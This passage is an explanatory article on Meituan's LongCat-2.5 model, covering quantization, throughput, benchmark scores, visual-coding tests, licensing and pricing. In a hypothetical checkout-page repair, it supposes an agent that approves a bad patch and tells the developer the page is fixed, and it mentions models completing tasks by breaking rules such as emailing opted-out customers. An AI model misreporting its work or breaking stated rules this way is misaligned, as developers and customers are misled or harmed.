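An expert multiplies each weight by its activation and adds up the results. With the original numbers, the sum is 1.048. With the levels, the chip computes 49 − 9 − 5 + 0 = 35 in whole numbers, then multiplies once by both step sizes to get 35 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.05. The individual errors happen to nearly cancel here, but in a real model they cancel only in part.

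Rounding becomes inaccurate when one number is much larger than the rest. If the first activation were 21 instead of 2.1, the step would have to grow to 3, and the other three activations would round to zero. Language models often produce such outliers, which is why four-bit activations are harder to use than four-bit weights.

According to 杨, Meituan reduces the error with FlatQuant, a method that transforms the numbers before rounding them. Any invertible matrix P can be used without changing the exact result:

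(xP)(P⁻¹W) = xW

Here x is the list of activations and W is the matrix of weights. The system can compute P⁻¹W once, in advance, so only the activations need extra computation while the model is running.

An example with two activations shows why this helps. If the activations are 13.2 and 0.8 and their weights are 0.5 and 1, the exact result is 6.6 + 0.8 = 7.4. Rounding with a step of 13.2 ÷ 7 turns 0.8 into zero, so the result drops to 6.6. Replacing the activations with their sum, 14, and their difference, 12.4, changes the matching weights to 0.75 and −0.25 and keeps the exact result at 7.4. With a step of 2, the new activations round to 14 and 12, which gives 10.5 − 3 = 7.5. Ignoring the rounding of the weights, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

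The sum and difference work because they are close in size, so neither leaves most of the 16 levels unused. FlatQuant learns its transformations instead of using a fixed one like this.

秦 reports that the four-bit version performed about as well as the original on the tasks Meituan evaluated, but doesn't name the tasks or give the scores. Long agent jobs would be the most useful test. A slightly worse token rarely matters in a short answer, but an agent generates many thousands of tokens, and one wrong file name can make its later steps go wrong.

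### Throughput and waiting time

Meituan compared the four-bit version with its own eight-bit version in a load test of the online service. The four-bit version's throughput, the total work done for all users, was about 40% higher for both reading input and writing output. The wait for the first token was about 16% shorter, and the time for each later token was about 20% shorter.

If the eight-bit version took 2 seconds to start and 50 milliseconds for each later token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 52 seconds. The four-bit version would take about 42. Users would notice the difference, but the time would fall by only about a fifth, even though the four-bit version is half the size.

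The gain in throughput is limited partly because only the experts use four-bit numbers. Running attention and exchanging tokens between chips take as long as before. If four-bit arithmetic made the experts exactly twice as fast and changed nothing else, a 40% gain in throughput would mean that the experts had previously taken about 57% of the time.

Throughput can also rise more than the speed each user sees. Cutting the time per token by 20% makes each conversation 1.25 times as fast. To reach 1.4 times the total output, the chips would also have to serve about 12% more conversations at once. Smaller weights make that possible by leaving more memory for users' texts. This calculation assumes that Meituan took both measurements under the same load.

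### Chip-hours and the missing comparison with Nvidia

None of these figures compares Chinese chips with Nvidia's. The 86% and 40% gains measure how much Meituan improved its own software on the hardware it had, so they don't show whether that hardware was nearly as fast as Nvidia's or several times slower. Nugraha quotes Meituan acknowledging in June that "the supporting software community is still less developed" than Nvidia's.

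Meituan hasn't published a training cost, but its figures for LongCat-2.0 allow a rough estimate of chip-hours. Meituan trained the model on about 35 trillion tokens, and 杨 reported a steady speed of just over one trillion tokens a day. That suggests about 35 days of training, which agrees with Tabbit's "more than a month". With 50,000 chips running throughout, the total is 1.75 million chip-days, or 42 million chip-hours. Meituan's model card gives "millions" of accelerator-days, so the estimate is in the right range or somewhat low.

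Pretraining took roughly 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb used earlier. Dividing by 42 million chip-hours gives about 67 trillion useful operations per second for each chip. Judging whether that is good requires knowing which chip Meituan used and its rated speed. 杨 reported that Meituan had achieved a 1.5-fold increase in the share of the rated speed that training used, but did not give the final share.

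The cost in money is even less certain. Every dollar charged per chip-hour would add $42 million to the bill, but Meituan hasn't said what it pays. The total would also leave out failed experiments, staff and all training after the first stage. A fair comparison with Nvidia would require training the same model on both kinds of chip and measuring the hours, electricity and money needed to reach the same accuracy.

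There isn't enough information to make even this rough estimate for LongCat-2.5. At LongCat-2.0's pace, the several trillion tokens of long-context training would have taken only a few days, but million-token texts are slower to process, and Meituan may have used a smaller cluster.

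## How does it score against its predecessor and its rivals?

In Meituan's tests, LongCat-2.5 is far better at coding than LongCat-2.0. It roughly matches Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, on several tests, but scores 15 points lower on a newer and harder set of terminal tasks. All LongCat-2.5 scores below come from Meituan.

The launch results covered nine benchmarks, according to 快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), a brief on a Chinese technology news site. Some of them, including Vision2Web and 3DCodeBench, test visual work. The others test work with code, business software and the web:

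- **Terminal-Bench:** complete a technical job in a computer terminal, in fields from machine learning to security.
- **DeepSWE:** repair the code of an existing software project.
- **SWE Atlas:** answer technical questions about a codebase.
- **AutomationBench:** carry out office workflows by sending commands to online business software.
- **BrowseComp:** track down facts that are hard to find on the web.
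- **LongCatClawBench:** complete general agent tasks, in a test that Meituan built itself.

The table gives the scores out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are OpenAI models.

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.5 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.4 | LongCat-2.0: 70.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: within one point |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.5 | Claude Opus 5: 53.9. GPT-5.6 Sol: lower |
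| DeepSWE 1.1 | 64.6 | LongCat-2.0: 9.7. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: higher |
| SWE Atlas questions | 58.3 | LongCat-2.0: 33.1 |
| AutomationBench | 51.8 | Claude Opus 5: 50.3. GPT-5.6 Sol: lower |
| BrowseComp | 91.9 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5: lower |

Franzen reported the comparisons with LongCat-2.0, the Terminal-Bench comparisons with Opus 5, and DeepSeek's lead on DeepSWE. 快科技 reported the automation and browsing results.

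### Gains over LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.5 improved on all three tests that have scores for both versions. Percentage gains are hard to compare when they start from different levels, so this paragraph uses odds, the number of tasks a model solves for each one it fails. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the odds rose from 2.4 for LongCat-2.0 to 7.6 for LongCat-2.5, about threefold. They also rose nearly threefold on SWE Atlas, and 17-fold on DeepSWE, from about 0.11 to 1.8.

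The DeepSWE gain therefore needs a separate explanation. It may come from LongCat-2.5's training on GitHub repair tasks, which are close to what DeepSWE measures. The gain was much smaller on answering questions about a codebase, which is less similar to that training.

Alternatively, LongCat-2.0 may have done badly for reasons largely unrelated to programming skill. Meituan's model card gives it 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.7 and three points behind GPT-5.5. A score below 10 on software repair is surprisingly low for a model that does this well on terminal tasks. It may have had trouble using the tools in the DeepSWE harness, or run out of time on long tasks.

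Users would benefit either way, but if the second explanation is right, the model's programming has improved less than the score suggests. Running LongCat-2.0 on DeepSWE in a second harness would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, the gains on the other two tests are a better guide to the model's general improvement.

### Why near-parity became a 15-point gap

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 points. LongCat-2.5 scored 88.4, which means it solved about 79 of them. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it, a gap smaller than the value of a single task, so the three models effectively tied.

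They tied near the top of the scale, where a better model can't score much higher. *SvelteBench*, a small test of writing components for the web framework Svelte, is an extreme case. Its leaderboard lists 39 models with perfect scores, including Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra is in 41st place with 98.9%.

The Terminal-Bench team said it made a harder test because the leading models nearly always solved many of the old tasks. In July 2026 the team released version 3.0 with 74 new tasks, and the best models solved only about 34% of them.

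Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight of the 74 tasks: two that every current model solved every time, two that models refused to attempt, two with public solutions and two with technical faults. It also fixed 19 others. The new version changed how much time and computing power a model gets, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

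Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so LongCat-2.5's score of 38.5 means it solved about 25 of them, and Opus 5's 53.9 means it solved about 36. Both scores are far below the maximum, so the benchmark can still distinguish the two models.

The ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole change. On version 4.0, Opus 5's odds of solving a task were 1.87 times LongCat-2.5's (1.17 against 0.63). If it had the same advantage on version 2.1, where LongCat-2.5's odds were 7.6, its odds would be 7.6 × 1.87 = 14.2, or a score of 93.4%. The ceiling could therefore shrink the gap from 15 points to about five, but Meituan's results put the two models within one point of each other.

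Familiarity with this kind of task is a likely cause. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a leaderboard page with a history of the benchmark, dates version 2.0 to November 2025. Version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks but kept the total at 89. Developers therefore had about a year to train their models on similar problems, whether or not they used the tasks themselves. LongCat-2.5 may have gained more from this than Opus 5 did. Some of the 2.1 tasks may also still have faults that make them impossible to solve, which would limit the better model's score.

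Chance could also affect the gap. With one attempt at each of 66 tasks, a score near 40% or 50% has a typical random error of about six points. Repeated attempts reduce that error, as does testing both models on the same tasks. The true gap could easily be 10 or 20 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

The tie on version 2.1 may be more relevant to a team with routine terminal work, since both models can do most of that version's tasks. Version 4.0, where Opus 5 has a clear lead, is a better guide for jobs that current models often fail.

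### Automation, browsing and Meituan's own test

LongCat-2.5 leads Opus 5 by 1.5 points on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the firm's testing methods, lists 657 tasks for its own version of this benchmark. If Meituan's version is about as large, the lead is about ten tasks, and each score has a random error of about two points. That makes this result a tie as well. Tying with Opus 5 is still a good result for a model that anyone can download.

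Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while completing it. For example, a model told to send a discount code to a shop's regular customers, except those who have opted out of marketing, would get zero if it also emailed the customers who had opted out. A merchant who lets an agent act on real accounts would want this kind of scoring. A model that often completes tasks by breaking such rules could score much lower here than under a more lenient system.

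On BrowseComp, LongCat-2.5 came first among the five models in the launch results. Its score of 91.9 is again close to the maximum, so a small lead would be weak evidence that one model is better at research. The test also rewards finding a short, checkable answer, which takes different skills from weighing conflicting sources or writing a sound report.

LongCat-2.5 also came first on LongCatClawBench, which 智东西 describes as a benchmark of general agent tasks. Meituan made the benchmark itself, and it is the basis for the site's headline claim that the model beat Opus 5 in a "general agent test".

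Meituan built its own benchmark for merchant agents because public ones contain few of the jobs that restaurant owners and shopkeepers need done, which is a good reason. But Meituan also chose the tasks, wrote the marking rules and trained the model, so the model may do well because its training resembled the test, even without any cheating. The result would be more convincing if Meituan published the tasks and the scoring program so that other developers could run their own models on them.

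### The choice of rivals and settings

The Terminal-Bench scores fit Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.5 falls between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. On version 2.1, Opus 4.8 scored 78.9, according to the LongCat-2.0 model card, nearly ten points below LongCat-2.5. LongCat-2.5 scored 38.5 on version 4.0, while Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 on version 3.0. Some of the tasks changed between those versions, but the gap suggests that Opus 4.8 would also score well below LongCat-2.5 on version 4.0.

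By the launch, both main rivals in the comparison had successors in GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 29 September, and Opus 5.5. Franzen takes the choice of older models as a sign that Meituan is competing on price rather than trying to match the newest ones.

A more innocent explanation is that testing a rival on nine benchmarks takes time and money, and Meituan may have finished before the newer models came out. But it could have used published scores for those models, as it did for other parts of its comparison. Franzen found Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for both on the public leaderboard a week after the launch.

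Mixing published scores with Meituan's own runs is also a problem, because the harness affects the result. Anthropic would normally publish a score from a harness that suits Claude, and Claude might do worse if Meituan ran it in one that suited LongCat. A published score is therefore usually harder to beat, so readers need to know which scores were published and which came from Meituan's runs. In the LongCat-2.0 model card, Meituan marked the published scores with a star and ran everything else in one harness.

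This matters most where the scores are close. A different harness could easily reverse a 1.5-point lead on AutomationBench, but it would need an unusually large effect to close a 15-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its overall index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where each task cost ten times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol's score varied by 20 points across settings. Those differences are larger than the gap between Opus 5 and LongCat-2.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Whether a model beats Opus can therefore depend on the effort setting, so a fair comparison has to give the setting for both models, and preferably the cost as well.

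### How outside tests rank open-weight models

On launch day, 智东西 reporters had LongCat-2.5 analyze Amazon's third-quarter results and turn them into a presentation with charts. They found no errors in the figures on a first check and thought the analysis fairly complete, but they found some conclusions too absolute and some pages too crowded. This outside impression is useful, but it is based on one attempt with one company's results.

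Two of Meituan's results would be fairly easy to check independently. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* ranked 65 models in late November by their average on three tests, with three attempts at each task. The tests include Terminal-Bench 4.1, a slightly newer version of the test on which LongCat-2.5 trailed Opus 5, and a set of 124 SWE Atlas questions. Adding LongCat-2.5 to the leaderboard would also compare it with its rivals under the same conditions.

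The third test, FrontierCode, grades code on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, which Meituan's coding scores don't measure. Code can pass every test and still be a poor contribution, for instance because it rewrites far more than necessary or ignores the project's style. The 132 tasks come from real open-source projects and are kept private, so developers can't train models on them.

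Open-weight models in general look weaker in outside tests than in their developers' own. On 27 October, six days before LongCat-2.5 came out, Artificial Analysis published the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the score. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with 46. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 12 points, up from 3 in the previous version of the index.

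Even the 12-point gap understated the difference, because Moonshot AI had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shared the lead with 32 points each, 26 behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The scores may have fallen because the new questions are secret. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨亮, 2026) argues that scores which developers had raised by optimizing for public questions fell once the questions became private. If so, there is reason to discount the scores that Meituan reports on public benchmarks in a similar way.

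The individual results only partly support this argument. Each test's contribution to the gap is the difference between Opus 5.5's and Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores, multiplied by the test's weight. Four tests account for nearly all of the 12-point gap, and the contributions of the others roughly cancel out.

| Test | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
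| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | No | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | Yes | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard part (physics) | Yes | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |

The two tests that aren't private contribute about 6.9 points, and the two private ones about 4.7. Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it. But HLE-Diamond is a refined version of an exam that has been public since early 2025, and Kimi trails by 31 points on it. Harder questions and a wider range of subjects seem to matter at least as much as keeping the questions private. Open-weight models may know less science and be worse at difficult research tasks.

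The coding results fit 杨亮's argument better. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but was more than 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on the private FrontierCode. The two tests measure different things, so training on public tasks isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Still, a team that wants a model to contribute to its own private codebase should give more weight to the FrontierCode result.

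LongCat-2.5's Terminal-Bench score of 38.5 is higher than any in the chart published when Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July, although the tasks have changed since. GPT-5.6 Sol led that chart with 34.4%, and GLM 5.2, the only Chinese model in it, solved 5.1% of the tasks. By the time Meituan launched LongCat-2.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored more than 28 points higher on the same version of the test as LongCat-2.5, though Artificial Analysis and Meituan may have used different harnesses.

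杨亮 reports that Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi's weights by 4 November. If it did, a stronger downloadable model for terminal work was available five days before LongCat-2.5's weights appeared.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat LongCat-2.5 on DeepSWE in the launch comparison, and an October version of the DeepSeek model scored 32 on the index. If the two models are about equally capable overall, LongCat-2.5 would also score in the low thirties, some 25 points behind Opus 5.5. This is a rough estimate based on one shared test, and LongCat-2.5 could well do better or worse. Its strongest results wouldn't help it much, though, because automation makes up only 5% of the index and BrowseComp isn't part of it.

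## How well does it do work that needs both visual judgment and coding?

A model can do well on DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench mostly by reading text. Franzen argues that LongCat-2.5 is most worth trying for work that also needs vision, such as fixing a shop's broken checkout page from a screenshot.

### From screenshot to repaired page

Suppose a checkout page on phones has a bar with the order total that stays at the bottom of the screen. The bar is 80 pixels high, and the page leaves 80 pixels free for it. Then a developer adds a discount code field to the bar, which makes it 140 pixels high. It now covers the last 60 pixels of the page's content, where the "Pay" button is.

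The model first has to notice the fault. The screenshot shows a tidy page without a "Pay" button, and a model could describe the page accurately without realizing that the button is missing. Smaller faults are harder to see because each image token in LongCat-Next covers a 28-by-28-pixel patch, which barely changes when a button is two pixels out of line.

Next, the model has to find the code. It can search the project for words in the screenshot, such as "Order total", but those words may be in a translation file, while the number 80 is in a style file that several pages share. This step takes the same skill as answering questions about a codebase, which LongCat-2.5 does much better than its predecessor.

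The patch is short but easy to get wrong. A good one makes the free space adjust to the bar's actual height. Changing 80 to 140 would also fix the layout in the screenshot, but the button would disappear again when a long message made the bar taller. Placing the button in front of the bar would hide the total instead.

Finally, the model has to open the page at phone width, scroll to the bottom and judge whether it looks right. If it opens the page at desktop width, where the bar doesn't appear, it will find nothing wrong and report success.

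The last step matters because errors accumulate. If the model gets each of the first three steps right 90% of the time, it writes a correct patch 73% of the time. If the browser check catches two-thirds of the bad patches and the model retries each one once with the same odds, the success rate rises to 86%. But in 9% of cases, the model would approve a bad first patch and tell the developer the page was fixed.

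### Vision2Web

Meituan's launch comparison included two benchmarks that cover parts of this work. One of them, *Vision2Web*, tests whether an agent can build a website from pictures of it. He, Hong and colleagues (2026) used automatic filters to narrow pages from a public web collection to 7,391, then chose the final 193 tasks, which have three levels, by hand. The scores below are out of 100 and come from two models released in 2025, running in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

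| Level | Tasks | What the agent gets | What it has to build | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | 100 | Pictures of one page on a desktop, tablet and phone | A page that matches all three | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| Interactive pages | 66 | About six pictures and notes on how the pages connect | Several linked pages | 56.6 | 35.2 |
| Full website | 27 | Eight or nine pictures and a list of requirements | A working site that also stores data | 48.0 | 17.2 |

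Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on single pages but far worse on full websites, so copying a page's appearance is evidently a different skill from making a whole site work.

On the two harder levels, another AI agent tests the site by using it as a visitor would. Each check gives the agent a goal, a set of actions and the result that counts as a pass. On a shop's website, He and colleagues test browsing, the shopping cart and the checkout in separate sequences, so a broken cart doesn't hide whether the checkout works. The functional score is the share of checks that pass. For the visual score, a vision model compares each finished page with the original picture, one block at a time. Single pages get only a visual score.

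Both AI graders make mistakes. The testing agent agreed with human reviewers on 218 of 250 checks, or 87%. The visual grader's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's, compared with 0.78 between two people. These errors probably matter more when judging a single website than when comparing models. When He and colleagues switched to a different testing agent, the overall functional score changed by only 0.3 points and the ranking stayed the same.

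On full websites, Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the checks on navigation but only 49% on forms and 43% on state, meaning whether the site keeps track of things such as the contents of a cart. The stronger agents usually built the normal path through a site and left out unusual cases. A checkout page built that way might accept a valid card but mishandle an expired one.

Vision2Web scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5 averaged 34.1 on full websites in OpenHands and 16.5 in Claude Code.

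The benchmark's agents start a new site, though, so it doesn't test repairs like the one in the checkout example. That agent has to find one wrong number in code that other people wrote and leave the rest alone.

### 3DCodeBench

*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build a 3D object by writing a program. It covers 212 kinds of object, including crabs, dragonflies and bathroom sinks. The model gets a written description, sometimes with pictures, and writes a script for Blender 5.0, a free 3D modeling program. The median reference script is 387 lines long.

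The benchmark first checks whether the script runs and produces an object. If it does, the benchmark renders the object from four angles, measures how similar the pictures are to those of a reference object, and compares the two shapes directly. Visitors to a public website also vote on pairs of objects, and had cast about 3,100 votes when the paper came out. The best automatic measure of similarity correlated at 0.96 with the voters' ratings of the 12 models.

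Many scripts failed because they used commands that Blender 5.0 had changed. Others ran but produced objects with disconnected or floating parts. Gao and colleagues found that seeing error messages helped the models fix crashes. On average, 69% of scripts ran at the first attempt, and 97% ran within three attempts.

When the models had a full coding harness, in which they could run Blender and revise their scripts freely, 99.5% of scripts ran, but the objects were no closer to the references than those from a single prompt. The models got error messages for faulty commands but no comparable feedback on visual mistakes such as a floating leg. They could also stop as soon as Blender had produced an object, so they had little reason to improve its shape.

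The page loads without an error even though the "Pay" button is covered, so the agent has to spot the fault by looking, as it does with the floating leg.

### Why LongCat-2.5 leads on only one of them

LongCat-2.5 scored 55.4 on 3DCodeBench, narrowly beating the two Claude and two GPT models in Meituan's comparison, according to 快科技. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5 came first on Vision2Web.

The 3DCodeBench score is for text-to-3D tasks, in which the model starts from a description with no pictures. The score therefore shows that LongCat-2.5 can use Blender's commands and work out how the parts of an object fit together, but it is little evidence of how well the model interprets images. Vision2Web is the better guide to the checkout job because all its tasks start from pictures. LongCat-2.5 scores lower than Opus 5 on that benchmark.

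The main results in the 3DCodeBench paper use several separate measures, so it isn't clear what the 55.4 represents. It probably isn't the share of scripts that ran, since the older Claude Opus 4.7 reached 89% on text prompts at the first attempt. It may be a similarity score or a combination of measures. 快科技 calls LongCat-2.5's lead small but also calls its advantage in 3D generation obvious. A small lead is weak evidence, because even a simple pass rate on 212 objects would have a random error of about three points.

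Opus 5's lead on Vision2Web could likewise come from handling long tasks better rather than from better vision. Building a full website is a long task, and Opus 5 is also well ahead on the hard terminal tasks, which depend much less on images. Scores for each level of Vision2Web would help separate the two explanations. If LongCat-2.5 matched Opus 5 on static pages but fell behind on full websites, its weakness would be in planning and building. A gap on static pages would point to its vision.

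### Demonstrations and a launch-day test

Meituan's own examples look impressive. In one, LongCat-2.5 wrote a web page with a fluid simulation, where clicking or dragging the mouse makes ink flow across the screen. In another, it built a 3D model of a bronze tree from Sanxingdui, an archaeological site in southwestern China. According to 智东西, visitors can turn the tree, zoom in and open panels of information. Its description doesn't cover whether the branches match those of the real tree, which a museum would need to know.

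A more modest example clearly starts with a picture. The user uploads a photo of a venue and describes an event, and the model makes an invitation page where guests can sign up and the organizer can view and export the list. This may be more useful to a small business than the flowing ink example.

Meituan also promoted work by outside developers, including a site for a car launch, a fantasy game interface and a site for managing a shop. These examples don't show how many attempts each took or how much a person corrected afterward. Franzen adds that a real shop has to meet a higher standard than a prototype because its code must also be accessible and easy to maintain.

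The shop-management site is closest to Meituan's business, and it may belong to a difficult category. He et al. found that agents did worst on this kind of business software, which has many pages and complex interactions. Opus 4.5 passed 40% of the functional checks on these sites, compared with 65% on shopping and other transaction sites. But the pattern isn't as consistent as they report, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43% of the checks on business software and only 14% on transaction sites. With 27 full websites spread over four categories, a few unusual tasks could account for such differences.

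智东西's reporters tried the model on launch day. They asked for a web animation of a pelican riding a bicycle and got a fairly complete one, with a clear subject, a consistent style and plenty of detail, though the pelican's scarf sat slightly crooked. They found the model fast and its pages attractive, but thought it could do better on fine details, spatial relationships and which objects should appear in front of others. The last weakness also fits the checkout bug, in which one object covers another.

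The reporters' slides about Amazon's results, described earlier, had varied charts, but some of the text was too small. A model that checked its slides visually should have caught that.

The pelican is a weak test because so many people use it that developers may have trained their models on it. In *KIMI K3.1 Pro前端效果* (2026), a user of the Chinese forum Linux.do thought Kimi K3.1 Pro had obviously learned its pelican from OpenAI's Astra. On private prompts, such as one for a dragon coiled around a palace in the clouds, the user judged Kimi far worse than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is one person's opinion of a few pictures, but it suggests that great skill in a terminal may not carry over to visual work, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

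The pelican animation also began with a written request. As of early December, no one outside Meituan seems to have published a test in which LongCat-2.5 repairs a page from a screenshot, so a team that wants it for this work should run its own trial.

### A fair trial

Franzen suggests starting with a visual bug that the team has already fixed. The team restores a test copy of the project to its state before the fix and deletes the later Git history, so the agent can't look up the answer. It then gives the agent the old screenshot, a short instruction that doesn't name the cause, and a browser for viewing the patched page.

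A known fix proves that the bug can be repaired and gives reviewers something to compare with the agent's patch. They shouldn't require the same code, since another solution may be just as good. For the covered "Pay" button, they could check the following.

| What to check | How | A bad patch this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Read the changed lines and try a taller bar | One that replaces 80 with 140 |
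| Screen sizes | Open the page at 390, 768 and 1,440 pixels wide | One that works only at the screenshot's width |
| Keyboard | Press Tab until "Pay" is selected, then press Enter | One with a clickable box that looks like a button but that Tab skips |
| The team's components | Look for the shop's standard button and spacing | One with a hand-made copy that won't change when the team updates its design |
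| Function | Place test orders with and without a discount | One that looks right but charges the wrong amount |

Any of these bad patches could look perfect in a new screenshot at the original size. A button that Tab skips would stop people who can't use a mouse from buying anything. The check on components matters even more when the agent turns a design into a new page, because a model can imitate a button's appearance without using the team's code for it.

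Testing the model on each bug twice, once with the screenshot and once with a written description of the fault, would show where it struggles. If it succeeds only with the description, it has trouble seeing the problem. If it fails both times, the difficulty is more likely in finding or changing the code, and a model with better vision might not help.

The trial also needs enough bugs. Twenty can show whether LongCat-2.5 is useful, but they are too few to choose between two models of similar quality. Suppose LongCat-2.5 repairs 14 of 20 and a more expensive model repairs 17. If only one model succeeds on five of the bugs, and the expensive model repairs four of those five, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time. With 100 bugs and the same proportions, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

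### Bugs that need a video

Some faults, such as a "Pay" button that jumps while the page loads, don't show up in a single screenshot. A screen recording would capture them, but it is harder to send. Developers can put an image directly into a request to Meituan's API, but the documented method for video takes only a URL, as Franzen points out. They would have to host the recording at a web address that Meituan's servers can reach, which is awkward if it contains customers' names or an unreleased design.

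Some other Chinese developers accept video in more ways. According to its *Video Understanding* guide, Xiaomi also accepts video in Base64, which encodes a file as text so that it can be included in the request. StepFun accepts Base64 too, as well as files uploaded beforehand. The company running the model would still receive the recording, but the team wouldn't have to create a link that someone else might find.

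The team could instead send LongCat-2.5 still frames from the recording, each labeled with its time. Ten frames per second would probably be enough to show a jumping button. At that rate, two seconds of a 390-by-844-pixel screen would take 20 images, or about 8,400 tokens at LongCat-Next's patch size, which is a small part of the context window.

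## What does the MIT License allow, and what does it cost to run the model?

The MIT License, which began as a license for ordinary software, lets anyone with a copy of the licensed work use, change, share or sell it for any purpose, without paying. Whoever passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and the license text. The work comes without a warranty, so users bear the risk if it doesn't work.

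Suppose a hotel-software company trains LongCat-2.5 further on booking requests and sells the result. 杨 reports that commercial use and further training need no extra authorization. The company can keep its improved weights private, which some other software licenses would forbid, but it must include Meituan's notice with each copy it sells. If the model cancels bookings by mistake, the license rules out a claim against Meituan.

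The notice only has to accompany copies of the model. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through a website, it isn't distributing copies and doesn't have to mention LongCat. People who use Meituan's own API don't receive a copy, so Meituan's terms of service apply to them instead of the MIT License.

Some Chinese developers require more credit than the MIT License does. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K2.5 lists the license as "modified-mit". In 2025, its modified license for the original Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Meituan takes in about 35 billion yuan a month, so it would have had to display that name if it had used the model in its app. MiniMax has also added an attribution rule to the MIT terms. Under the standard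 MIT License, a rival delivery service could build LongCat-2.5 into its app without telling anyone.

Meituan's team told 杨 that the company gave up that credit to encourage wider use. The team also said that Chinese computing power is a long-term investment, and that chips, software frameworks and applications have to improve together. Although the team didn't make this connection, a permissive license could help, because every company that runs LongCat-2.5 on Chinese chips has a reason to fix the software for them.

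### Trademarks and patents

In the model card for LongCat-2.0, Meituan says the license "does not grant any rights to use Meituan trademarks or patents". The card for LongCat-Video, its 2025 video generator, has the same sentence. LongCat-2.5 probably has it too, but a company planning a product should check the license file that comes with the weights.

The trademark part has a limited effect. The hotel-software company couldn't put Meituan's logo on its product or imply that Meituan had approved it.

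Patents could matter more because they cover methods, regardless of who wrote the files. If Meituan held a patent on its way of choosing tokens for sparse attention, anyone who ran the model would be using the patented method. The standard MIT text doesn't mention patents. Some lawyers argue that permission to use and sell software must include permission to use any patents it depends on, and Meituan's added sentence seems intended to rule out that argument. But Meituan also writes in the card that nothing in it alters or restricts the MIT License, so it's unclear how a court would read the two together.

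A lawsuit against an ordinary user seems unlikely, since Meituan has publicly invited commercial use. A large company with cautious lawyers might still prefer a model under the Apache License 2.0, which is also permissive but explicitly grants patent rights.

### Is LongCat-2.5 open source?

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under the AI definition, anyone must be able to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must publish three things to make studying and modifying it realistic.

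| What the definition requires | What Meituan has released |
|---|---|
| The parameters, under open terms | The weights, under the MIT License |
| The complete code for training and running the system | Support for running LongCat-2.0 in open software; no training code in the launch coverage of 2.5 |
| Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | General descriptions, such as public GitHub projects and several trillion tokens of long-context training |

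LongCat-2.5 meets the first requirement but seems to fail the other two, so it isn't open source by this definition, even though it has a standard open-source license.

The definition doesn't require a developer to publish all its data. Meituan could keep its internal code private and still qualify if it described that code in enough detail, explained how it selected and processed all the data, and said where others could get the public data. Some free-software advocates consider this too lenient. The definition still requires far more than Meituan has done, and more than most developers of open-weight models do.

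Meituan has also explained LongCat-2.5 less fully than LongCat-Flash, which had a long technical report. A GitHub page doesn't necessarily provide the missing detail. Nugraha found that LongCat-2.0's page contained a description, the license and three images, but no program code.

The hotel-software company could manage without the missing parts, because it can fine-tune the weights on its own data. A researcher could not tell from the weights alone whether Terminal-Bench tasks were in the training data.

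### API prices

Meituan's API charges a limited-time price for LongCat-2.5 of $0.30 per million uncached input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Input is everything sent to the model, and output is everything it generates, including its reasoning. A job with a million uncached input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $0.30 + $0.06 = $0.36.

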